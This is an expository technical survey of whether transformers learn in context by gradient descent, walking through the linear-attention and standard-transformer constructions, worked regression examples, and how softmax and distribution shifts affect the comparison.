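# Do transformers learn by gradient descent in context? Constructions, simplified models and behaviour outside the training distribution

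## What would it mean for a transformer to run a learning algorithm?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, which developers set during training and usually leave fixed afterwards. In-context learning is the improvement in a transformer's predictions that comes from examples in its prompt, with the weights unchanged. A small prompt of number pairs gives the idea:

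1 → 3, 2 → 5, 4 → 9, 7 → ?

Most people would notice that each output is twice the input plus one, and answer 15. Language models can handle harder versions of this task. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave models of 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy input-output pairs from randomly generated functions. The models' average error fell as the number of pairs grew, and generally approached that of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method used as a near-optimal reference. It also stayed well below the error expected from copying the output of the nearest earlier input, so simple lookup does not explain the result.

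A transformer can turn a list of examples in its prompt into a prediction for a new input. In ordinary machine learning, a learning algorithm does this. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) proposed that the transformer's forward pass (the single run of calculation from prompt to output) carries out gradient descent on a loss built from the examples. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how one interprets the proposal.

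### Tokens and attention

A transformer operates on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, which the network converts into a vector (a list of numbers). Regression experiments put numbers directly into the vectors. For instance, von Oswald and colleagues put each example $(x_i, y_i)$ into one token and the final input into another, with a zero in place of its label.

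Attention layers move information between tokens. From each token $e_i$ the layer computes a query $q_i = W_Q e_i$, a key $k_i = W_K e_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V e_i$, where the three matrices are part of the network's weights. It then updates token $j$ by adding a weighted average of the values:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i a_{ij} v_i, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_j)}{\sum_m \exp(k_m^\top q_j)}$$

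The matrix $P$ is another set of weights. The fraction on the right is the softmax, which converts matching scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A standard transformer, such as GPT-2, runs several of these attention operations side by side in each layer. It also contains MLPs, which are small networks that transform each token separately, and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors. Researchers also use "query" for the final input in the prompt, whose label the model must predict, and the word has that meaning from here on unless it refers to attention vectors.

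Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i (k_i^\top q_j)\, v_i$$

The scores 2, 1 and 0 now stay as they are, and a score can also be negative. Keys, queries and values each depend linearly on the tokens, so the output is a cubic polynomial in the numbers in the prompt. This change makes the layer far easier to analyse, but also different from the layers in deployed models. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one such layer, with suitable weights, can reproduce a step of gradient descent.

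### The regression task

Most of the research uses a task that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, put into its standard form. A random process picks a function $f$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_{k+1}$, and the labels are $y_i = f(x_i)$. The network $M_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, predicts each label from the pairs before it. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average squared error over all these predictions:

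$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(M_\theta(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_i,y_i,x_{i+1}) - y_{i+1}\Big)^2\right]$$

The expectation is over both functions and inputs, so a network cannot do well by learning any one function. Theoretical papers often measure the loss only on the final query and study the population loss, which is the average loss over infinitely many tasks.

In their main experiment, Garg and colleagues used linear functions $f(x) = w^\top x$ in 20 dimensions, with the entries of both $w$ and $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters from scratch on 32 million random prompts that contained no text. They measured squared error divided by the dimension, so always answering zero would give an error of about 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after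 40. Least squares reaches an error of exactly 0 after 20 examples, because 20 noise-free examples determine the 20 unknown coefficients. The transformer came close to least squares at every prompt length they considered, and far outperformed nearest neighbours and a simple averaging rule.

Two results from Garg and colleagues seem to us a convincing case that the network does not store the functions from training and pick the best match. They calculated that even the best of the 32 million training functions would leave an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct functions, and it reached an error similar to the original model's, although the best of those functions would have left an error of about 0.5. These results don't show which procedure the network uses instead.

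### The candidate algorithms

Three textbook methods come up constantly as candidates. All of them look for a weight vector $w$ that fits the $n$ examples in the prompt, starting from the squared loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^\top x_i - y_i)^2.$$

Gradient descent (GD) starts from some guess, usually zero, and repeatedly moves $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With step size $\eta$, one step is

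$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Ordinary least squares (OLS) computes the minimum directly. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the inputs and $y$ holds the labels, the solution is $w = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and OLS usually takes the shortest by convention. GD starting from zero approaches the same solution if it runs long enough with a small enough step size.

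Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, which gives $w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$. The penalty $\lambda$ pulls the estimate towards zero, which helps when the labels are noisy. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) points out that ridge regression is the best predictor under squared error when the weights and noise both follow normal distributions centred on zero. The right $\lambda$ is then the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights.

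For a one-dimensional prompt with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, OLS finds $w = 2$ and predicts 6. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ finds $w \approx 1.67$ and predicts 5. A single GD step from zero with $\eta = 0.4$ gives $w = 0.4 \times (2 + 8)/2 = 2$, so it also predicts 6.

### Two levels of learning

"Learns by gradient descent" is ambiguous because learning happens at two levels. Nobody disputes that training adjusts $\theta$, which is millions of numbers in Garg and colleagues' model, by some form of gradient descent. Once training ends, $\theta$ is fixed, and the prompt determines the prediction through the network's activations, the temporary values it computes. The disputed claim is that these activations somehow carry an estimate of $w$, which is just 20 numbers in the same experiment, and that successive layers improve this estimate as successive GD steps would.

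Researchers call this arrangement meta-learning, since the outer process produces something that itself learns. Von Oswald and colleagues also connect it to "mesa-optimization", in which a trained network contains its own optimiser.

### Three claims to keep apart

The weakest claim is that a transformer can represent a given algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights makes the forward pass compute it. One proves this by writing down those weights. Akyürek and colleagues did this for a GD step and for a step of an exact ridge regression method. Since one architecture can represent several algorithms, such a proof does not establish which of them a trained network uses. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly points out that universality theorems establish that good weights exist, but not that training reaches them or that the approximation holds on longer prompts.

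A stronger claim is that training finds the algorithm. Supporting it requires analysing either the training process or the weights and activations of trained networks. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) analysed the training process for a single layer of linear attention. Extending their result to a standard 12-layer transformer requires a further argument.

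The remaining claim is that the trained network agrees with the algorithm out of distribution (OOD), on data unlike its training data. If training found weights that implemented the algorithm exactly, the two would always agree. In practice, training finds an approximation, and a discrepancy too small to notice on prompts like those in training may grow large on others.

Agreement with an algorithm is also different from accuracy. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) require a network to predict correctly from any examples that determine the function, whatever distribution they come from. OLS meets this standard for noise-free linear functions, but one GD step with a fixed step size does not, so a network that implemented that step faithfully would make the same errors. A failure on unfamiliar data can therefore be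 evidence that the network runs GD rather than OLS, depending on the size and direction of the error.

### Why matching errors are not enough

In the small example above, OLS and one GD step both predicted 6. With $\eta = 0.4$, the two methods agree on every one-dimensional prompt whose inputs have a mean square of 2.5, whatever the labels. An experimenter who tested only such prompts would never find a difference. If we double the inputs and keep the function, the examples become (2, 4) and (4, 8) and the query becomes 6. OLS predicts 12, which is correct, while the GD step gives $w = 8$ and predicts 48.

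Zhang and colleagues draw the same lesson for transformers, whose predictions can resemble those of OLS in some settings even though the underlying algorithm differs. Naim and colleagues measured this with linear functions. On familiar data, a transformer and a version of kernel ridge regression (ridge regression on transformed inputs) both had mean squared errors below 0.0001, but the two differed greatly when the coefficients covered a wider range. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same general problem in areas from medical imaging to language processing. A single training procedure can produce many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment.

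In the regression task, the best possible predictor under the training objective is OLS for Garg and colleagues' noise-free prompts and ridge regression for the noisy version. If training goes well, any sufficiently flexible network will come close to that predictor on data like its training data, whatever its internal steps. A close match in error is therefore mostly evidence that training worked, rather than evidence of how the network computes its predictions.

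Comparing predictions prompt by prompt is more informative than comparing average errors, since two methods can have the same average error but make different predictions. Akyürek and colleagues measure the average squared difference between two methods' predictions. They focus particularly on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where several linear functions fit the data perfectly and the choice among them reveals something about the method. They note that this comparison still measures agreement only in outputs.

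### Surrogates and shifts

Much of the evidence concerns a surrogate model, a simpler system that researchers analyse in place of the trained network. A surrogate can be a simplified architecture, such as the networks made only of linear attention that von Oswald and colleagues trained, a known algorithm, such as the OLS that Akyürek and colleagues use to describe a transformer's predictions, or a reduced copy of the trained network itself. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) made reduced copies of small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets. They compressed the keys and queries of one attention layer. With these reduced to four dimensions, a copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures but deviated considerably on new ones.

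Each kind of surrogate needs its own check against the real network, including on data outside the training distribution. Garg and colleagues tested several changes to the prompts, which Zhang and colleagues later sorted into task, covariate and query shifts. Changes of scale and prompt length are common enough to list separately.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The distribution of functions, or how labels depend on inputs | Training labels are exact; test labels contain noise |
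| Covariate | The distribution of the inputs $x$ | Training inputs vary equally in all directions; test inputs vary mostly in a few |
| Query | The query follows a different distribution from the examples beside it | Each coordinate keeps one sign across all the examples; the query's signs are random |
| Scale | The size of the inputs or of the function's weights | Test inputs are three times as large |
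| Prompt length | The number of examples | Training prompts contain 40 examples; test prompts contain more |

The categories overlap, because larger inputs are also a covariate shift and larger function weights are also a task shift. Some shifts also fail to distinguish between algorithms. Suppose the query is orthogonal to all the example inputs, so that the examples contain no information about its label. GD from zero, minimum-norm OLS and ridge regression then all predict zero. Garg and colleagues found that their transformer gave answers close to zero on such prompts, which is consistent with all three algorithms and so cannot show which one it resembles most.

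## How can an attention layer carry out a step of gradient descent?

With the right weights, one layer of linear attention performs exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this by giving the weights explicitly. The proof is only a few lines long, partly because it builds on the much older fact that a linear model trained by gradient descent makes its predictions through a kind of attention over its training examples.

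### The older link between attention and gradient descent

Suppose a linear model starts with weights $w_0$ and takes one GD step on the squared loss. The step adds a multiple of each training input to the weights:

$$w_1 = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i x_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \frac{\eta}{n}\,(y_i - w_0^\top x_i).$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is the model's error on one example, scaled by the step size. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then

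$$w_1^\top x = w_0^\top x + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The sum on the right is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the scaled errors as values and the new input as the query. Later steps add more terms of the same form. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, derive this result for any linear layer inside a deep network and credit the mathematics to Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. The attention version is a poor way to run a network because it has to store a key-value pair for each example used at each training step. A small digit classifier that Irie and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps required 384,000 pairs per layer.

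Linear attention computes $\sum_i v_i (k_i^\top q)$, which equals $\left(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\right) q$, so the layer can build a weight matrix from the prompt and apply it to the query. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention is equivalent, apart from normalisation, to a design from the early 1990s in which one network writes the weights of another as the input arrives.

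Schlag and colleagues also noticed a weakness. The layer only ever adds to the matrix, so once the prompt contains more keys than the keys have dimensions, stored values start to interfere with one another. They replaced the addition with an error-correcting rule from 1960, the delta rule:

$$W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(v - Wk)\,k^\top.$$

This is a GD step on the squared difference between $Wk$ and $v$, with step size $\beta$. So a modified linear attention layer that learned by GD on its context existed two years before von Oswald and colleagues published, as they acknowledge. Their advance was to show that the unmodified layer can also carry out a GD step. *Test-time regression* (2025) has since derived linear attention, fast-weight layers and softmax attention all from a regression of values on keys.

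The dual form assumes the errors are already known, but a layer that carries out GD has to compute them. The first step from $w_0 = 0$ is easy because the errors equal the labels, which are in the prompt. After that step the errors change, and the network needs somewhere to store the new ones.

### Changing the labels instead of the weights

The solution is to overwrite the labels. One GD step changes the weights by

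$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i,$$

and the loss after the step is

$$L(w+\Delta w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((w+\Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i\big)^2 = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w^\top x_i - (y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i)\big)^2.$$

The second equality regroups the terms so that the right-hand expression keeps the original weights and changes the labels to $y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i$. The error on each example stays the same, so the next GD step is the same as if the weights had been updated. A network can therefore keep $w$ fixed and subtract from each label the change in prediction from the latest step.

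An attention layer updates tokens and cannot change its own weights, so it has to carry out the gradient step through the tokens. If each token is $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$, the layer has to leave $x_j$ unchanged and subtract $\Delta w^\top x_j$ from $y_j$.

### The weights that do it

For a model with starting weights $w_0$, von Oswald and colleagues choose

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0^\top & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n}\, I.$$

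The key and query matrices delete the label, so the matching score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix turns token $i$ into $(0,\; w_0^\top x_i - y_i)$, which holds the starting model's error on that example. Substituting both into the formula for linear attention leaves $x_j$ unchanged and turns the label slot into

$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\,(x_i^\top x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta w^\top x_j.$$

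This is their Proposition 1. They state it for labels with several components, where $w_0^\top$ becomes a matrix and $-1$ becomes $-I$.

The layer updates the query token in the same way. The token's label slot starts at $-w_0^\top x_q$, where $x_q$ is the query input, and the layer subtracts $\Delta w^\top x_q$. The slot then holds $-(w_0+\Delta w)^\top x_q$, the negative of the updated model's prediction. The network's output layer can flip the sign. If $w_0 = 0$, the slot starts at zero, like the placeholder in the regression experiments.

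Other matrices would work equally well, because only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output. Multiplying one product by a constant and dividing the other by it also leaves the output unchanged. Comparing a trained layer with this construction therefore requires comparing these products, after correcting for scale.

### A worked example

For example, the pairs could be (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a query of 3, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2. The function is $y = 2x$, so the correct answer is 6. There are two examples, so $\eta/n = 0.2/2 = 0.1$.

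Ordinary gradient descent updates the weight by

$$w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,\big[(w-2)\cdot 1 + (2w-4)\cdot 2\big] = 0.5\,w + 1.$$

Starting from 0, the weight becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Multiplying by the query gives predictions of 3, 4.5 and 5.25.

The attention layer starts from the tokens (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). Since $w_0 = 0$, it subtracts $0.1 \times S \times x_j$ from each label, where $S$ is the sum of $x_i y_i$ over the two examples. At first $S = 1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4 = 10$, so each label decreases by $x_j$. If the same layer is applied again, it uses the new labels, for which $S = 5$.

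| | First example | Second example | Query token | Prediction | Weight under ordinary GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| After layer 3 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 | 1.75 |

The two routes agree at every step, although no token ever contains the weight. Each example token holds its target minus the current model's prediction, and the query token holds minus the model's prediction for the query. With 20-dimensional inputs, $w$ has 20 entries, but the query token contains only one number that depends on them.

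### Several layers make several steps

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning*, found the extension from one layer to many unclear in the original paper and supplied a formal proof. Let $w_\ell$ be the weights after $\ell$ GD steps from zero, and let $r_j^{(\ell)}$ be the label slot of example $j$ after $\ell$ layers. Each layer computes

$$r_j^{(\ell)} = r_j^{(\ell-1)} - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{(\ell-1)}\, x_i^\top x_j.$$

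By induction, every slot holds the remaining error after each layer. At the start, slot $i$ holds $y_i$, which is the error when the weights are zero. If every slot $i$ holds $y_i - w_{\ell-1}^\top x_i$ after $\ell-1$ layers, then layer $\ell$ subtracts $(w_\ell - w_{\ell-1})^\top x_j$ from slot $j$, which leaves $y_j - w_\ell^\top x_j$.

The network therefore converges in the same way as GD. If $w^*$ is a least-squares solution, each layer multiplies the difference $w_\ell - w^*$ by the matrix $I - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. In the worked example this matrix is the number $1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so the error halves from 6 to 3, 1.5 and 0.75. A learning rate of 0.4 would make this factor zero and solve the problem in one layer, while with a rate above 0.8 each extra layer would make the prediction worse.

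The construction depends on two details about which tokens attend to which. The first is whether the query token contributes to the sum. Von Oswald and colleagues exclude it, but remark that one can include it when the starting weights are close to zero. That works for a single layer, because the query's label slot is then zero and adds nothing. In a deeper network, as Ding and colleagues point out, later layers would use the unfinished prediction as a label. In the worked example, the second layer would use (3, −3) as a third data point, and the prediction would fall from 3 to 1.8 instead of rising to 4.5.

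The other detail is causal masking, which language models such as GPT-2 use to stop each token from attending to later ones. With a mask, the update to the first example's label can no longer use the second example. In the worked example, the same matrices then give 4.74 after two layers, which is closer to 6 than GD's 4.5, but only by chance. Ding and colleagues proved that, as layers are added, the masked network approaches the result of online gradient descent, which goes through the examples one at a time with a fixed step size. This may never reach the least-squares solution, even with unlimited examples. The stacked construction therefore applies, strictly, only to networks whose examples can all attend to one another.

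One step per layer also requires many layers when GD needs many steps. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested designing a layer that solves the whole regression problem at once, and *MesaNet* (2025) describes such a layer. The layer keeps the form of linear attention but uses the linear map that minimises a regularised regression loss over the keys and values seen so far. Engineers built this learning algorithm into the layer, so it is no evidence about what an ordinary transformer does.

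### Getting the input and label into one token

The construction depends on each token holding both $x_i$ and $y_i$. A gradient descent step needs the product $y_i\,(x_i^\top x_j)$, and attention forms this product by multiplying a value from token $i$ by a score computed with the same token's key. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are in separate tokens, neither token can provide both a key containing $x_i$ and a value containing $y_i$. Inputs and labels are in separate tokens in text and in Garg and colleagues' experiments.

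Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for softmax attention in *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data*. They proved that, with a particular form of attention weights and no positional information, a single layer's error does not shrink to zero however many examples the prompt contains. The layer makes nearly the same prediction for a function and for its negative, so its best prediction is roughly zero. In their experiments, with five-dimensional inputs and 30 examples, a two-layer network with a causal mask learned the task. Removing either the second layer or the mask made it fail.

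A first layer can solve the problem by copying. In Proposition 3 of von Oswald and colleagues, inputs and labels alternate, and each token also carries a vector $p_j$ that marks its position, with a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The keys contain only the position. The query matrix shifts the position by one, so token $j$ has a score of 1 with token $j+1$ and 0 with all others. The value from token $j+1$ contains its label minus $p_j$, and adding this to the input token replaces the position marker with the label:

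$$(x,\; p_j) + (0,\; y - p_j) = (x,\; y).$$

The leftover label tokens would get in the way of the next layer, but a second attention head can set them to zero.

The proposition covers both linear and softmax attention, but the softmax proof needs a small correction because it treats the scores of 1 and 0 as if softmax left them unchanged. In a prompt of 20 tokens, a score of 1 against nineteen zeros gives the right token only about 12.5% of the weight. Raising that score to 10 gives it 99.9%, so large enough scores can make the copy as accurate as needed, but never exact.

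This version also copies from the following token, which a causal mask forbids. A masked network can instead copy each input into the label token after it. Xing and colleagues saw a pattern of this kind when they added trainable positional information. Each label token put high weight on inputs in the first layer, and in their analysis it divides its attention about equally between its own input and itself. They also proved that exact matching isn't strictly necessary. A first layer that averages all the earlier tokens is enough, because the mask gives each position a different average. This is less accurate, since with $D$ examples in $d$ dimensions the error term in their proof is of order $\sqrt{d/\log D}$. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 reduces that by only about 30%.

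If inputs and targets arrive as separate tokens, a two-layer network needs one layer to copy them into the same token, which leaves only one for GD. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a network and found that it matched one GD step rather than two.

### Gradient descent on learned features

So far the layer can only fit linear functions. Proposition 2 removes this limit by placing an MLP before the attention layer. The MLP converts each input $x_i$ into a vector of features $m(x_i)$ and leaves the label alone. The attention layer then performs a GD step on

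$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w^\top m(x_i) - y_i\big)^2,$$

with the same matrices as before. Starting from zero, one step predicts

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\; m(x_i)^\top m(x_q).$$

The prediction is a sum of the labels, each weighted by how similar its input's features are to the query's. This similarity measure is called a kernel, and repeated gradient descent steps solve a kernel version of least squares.

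For example, suppose the prompt contains (1, 1) and (2, 4), from the function $y = x^2$, with the query 3. If the MLP computes $m(x) = x^2$, the attention layer receives (1, 1) and (4, 4) with the query 9, so the target is now linear in the input. With $\eta/n = 0.05$, one step gives a weight of $0.05 \times (1 + 16) = 0.85$ and a prediction of 7.65. A second step gives about 8.80, against a true value of 9.

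The MLP's own weights do not change while the network processes a prompt. Gradient descent adjusts only the final linear model, so the method succeeds on functions that are linear combinations of the features learned in training. Meta-learning researchers had long used a similar approach, sharing features across tasks and fitting a new output layer for each one. Real MLPs also process the whole token, including its label. If they altered the label slot or the features between attention layers, successive layers would no longer be taking steps on the same loss. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest avoiding this by using an MLP only in the first block. They leave open how a transformer with an MLP in every block would behave.

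### A construction from standard parts

Akyürek and colleagues independently reached a similar result with a network much closer to a real transformer. It has softmax attention, MLPs, layer normalisation and a causal mask, and it takes inputs and labels as separate tokens. They showed that a single layer can carry out any of four basic operations: copying numbers from one token to another, multiplying, dividing, and taking linear combinations. They then wrote gradient descent as a short program made of these operations.

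For a single example, the program copies $x_1$ into the token that holds $y_1$, computes the prediction $w^\top x_1$, subtracts the label, and multiplies the difference by $x_1$ to get the gradient. It then computes the new weights $w'$, copies them to the query token and takes their product with the query. This takes nine operations, including one for an optional penalty on large weights. Each example needs its own round, so the number of layers for one pass through $n$ examples is proportional to $n$. Von Oswald and colleagues use one layer to process all the examples together.

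Making standard parts do exact arithmetic takes some effort. The network copies by giving one token a far larger attention score than the rest. To get past layer normalisation, it pads each vector with a huge number, so that the normalisation divides by nearly the same amount every time. It multiplies using the curvature of GeLU, the smooth function inside GPT-2's MLPs:

$$ab \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{GeLU}(a) - \mathrm{GeLU}(b)\big).$$

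For 0.1 and 0.2 this gives 0.0195, close to the correct 0.02, but for 1 and 2 it gives 0.25 instead of 2. The network therefore has to shrink numbers before multiplying them and enlarge the result afterwards, and any fixed scale will fail on large enough inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues' linear layer multiplies exactly at any scale.

The GD program needs a hidden size (the length of each token's vector) that grows in proportion to $d$, the dimension of the inputs, or $O(d)$ in the usual notation. Akyürek and colleagues give a second program for exact ridge regression, which needs $O(d^2)$. Ridge regression requires the inverse of $X^\top X + \lambda I$. The program starts from the inverse of $\lambda I$ and corrects it for each example $x$ with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

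$$A^{-1} \;\leftarrow\; A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}x\,x^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with $\lambda = 1$, the inverse goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/6. Multiplying by $\sum_i x_i y_i = 10$ gives $w \approx 1.67$, the exact ridge solution. The extra space stores the inverse, which has $d^2$ entries. In 20 dimensions, the layouts in their proofs use roughly 80 numbers per token for GD and 1,300 for ridge regression, excluding positional information.

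These figures are upper bounds on what a transformer needs. Akyürek and colleagues say they are sufficient to implement each algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Their trained networks behaved much like ridge regression on 8-dimensional problems with a hidden size of only 16. That is too small to hold the 64 entries of the inverse in one token, so the networks were not running this program.

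### What the constructions assume

Von Oswald and colleagues' exact result holds only for attention without softmax. A GD step depends on the sign and size of each raw score $x_i^\top x_j$, which softmax does not preserve. Layer normalisation would also interfere, because it discards the overall size of a token. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026), which uses the stacked-layer argument to interpret a classifier, states that the proof does not cover softmax attention, normalisation or general nonlinear output layers. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects to the reliance on linear regression and on tokens that join inputs to labels. Propositions 2 and 3 partly address that objection, but they require additional layers with specific functions.

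The simplest version also assumes that the implicit model starts from zero weights. This seems to us a mild assumption for the standard regression task, where the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so zero is the natural first guess. It would be less natural if the functions shared a common slope. The value matrix would then have to contain a nonzero $w_0$, and the query token would have to start from $-w_0^\top x_q$.

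The construction also assumes a fixed number of examples, because the factor $\eta/n$ in the matrix $P$ is a constant. If the prompt in the worked example listed each pair three times, GD would still predict 3 after one step, because it averages over the examples. The attention layer sums over them, so it would predict 9. To follow GD at every prompt length, the layer would need some way to divide by the number of examples.

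All of these results show only what is possible. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) adds another construction, a linear-attention network that fits straight lines without assuming any distribution for their slopes and intercepts. Naim and colleagues accept that transformers can be constructed to simulate gradient-based updates, but argue that the errors of trained transformers don't look like those of a standard regression algorithm. The constructions give researchers something concrete to look for, since one leaves the remaining errors in the example tokens and another writes out the full weight vector. Whether training produces either arrangement is a separate question, which is simplest to study in a single layer of linear attention.

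## What other algorithms can be built in, and what does softmax change?

A transformer can represent many procedures besides gradient descent on the squared loss. Researchers have constructed weights that carry out ridge regression, logistic regression, matrix inversion and the training of a deep neural network. Some of this work uses softmax attention instead of linear attention, which leads to a different kind of gradient step.

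### Gradient descent on other losses

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds a family of algorithms from a single type of attention layer. Instead of a softmax, the layer applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and then divides the result by the number of examples. Each token holds an example, a flag that distinguishes examples from the query, and a copy of the current weight estimate $w$, which the tokens in von Oswald and colleagues' construction do not contain.

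Suppose the loss on one example is $\ell(s, y)$, where $s = w^\top x$ is the prediction and $\ell'$ is the derivative with respect to $s$. One GD step is then

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell'(w^\top x_i,\, y_i)\,x_i.$$

An attention head can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a\,w^\top x_i + b\,y_i + c)$ for every example, multiply each result by $x_i$, and average. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so it performs the gradient step if a weighted sum of such ReLUs equals $\ell'$. For the squared loss, two heads are enough, because $s - y = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y-s)$.

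Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, needs more heads. The derivative of its loss is a smooth curve that ReLUs can only approximate, and the number of heads grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. To guarantee near-optimal logistic regression, the construction uses up to about $d^3 n$ heads per layer. With $d = 20$ dimensions and $n = 40$ examples, that is 320,000 heads before constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 8 in a typical GPT-2-style model in these experiments.

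The number of layers depends on how quickly GD converges:

| Algorithm | Layers in the construction | What $\varepsilon$ limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | $\lceil 2\kappa \log(B_x B_w / 2\varepsilon) \rceil + 1$ | Error in the prediction |
| Logistic regression | $\lceil 2\kappa \log(L_g B_x B_w / \varepsilon) \rceil + 1$ | Error in the predicted probability |
| Lasso | $\lceil \beta B_w^2 / \varepsilon \rceil + 1$ | Excess training loss |
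| $L$ GD steps on a two-layer network | $2L$ | Error in each gradient step |

Here $B_x$ and $B_w$ bound the sizes of the inputs and the solution, and $L_g$ is the steepest slope of the logistic curve. The condition number $\kappa$ compares the loss's greatest and least curvature. For ridge regression it is $(\beta+\lambda)/(\alpha+\lambda)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$. A large $\kappa$ usually means the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. If $B_x B_w = 10$ and $\kappa = 2$, ridge regression takes 26 layers for an error of 0.01 and 36 layers for 0.001. Raising $\kappa$ to 100 increases the number of layers for an error of 0.01 to 1,244.

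Lasso is least squares with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. It suits problems where only a few inputs matter. Attention takes the gradient step, and the MLP then moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero. The number of layers needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so a tenth of the error takes about ten times as many layers.

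Bai and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the small approximation errors made by successive layers only add up. The loss of a two-layer neural network is not convex, and the errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps.

All these guarantees apply only to prompts within preset bounds. Tripling the inputs multiplies the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$ by nine, and the built-in step size may then be too large for GD to converge.

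### Choosing an algorithm from the prompt

The best ridge penalty depends on how noisy the labels are, which can vary from prompt to prompt. A statistician who didn't know the noise level could set some examples aside, fit the rest with several penalties, and keep the penalty that best predicts the held-out examples. Bai and colleagues built a transformer that does this. The flag in each token marks whether that example is for fitting or held out. Parallel heads run ridge regression with $K$ different penalties on the fitting examples. Three further layers measure each fit's loss on the held-out examples and output a blend of the fits that come close to the lowest loss.

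With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the best penalty in Bai and colleagues' setup is 0.01 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.25 if the standard deviation is 0.5. They prove that when each prompt has one of $K$ noise levels, the transformer's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most the order of $(\log K/n)^{1/3}$. Reducing this bound tenfold takes a thousand times as many examples.

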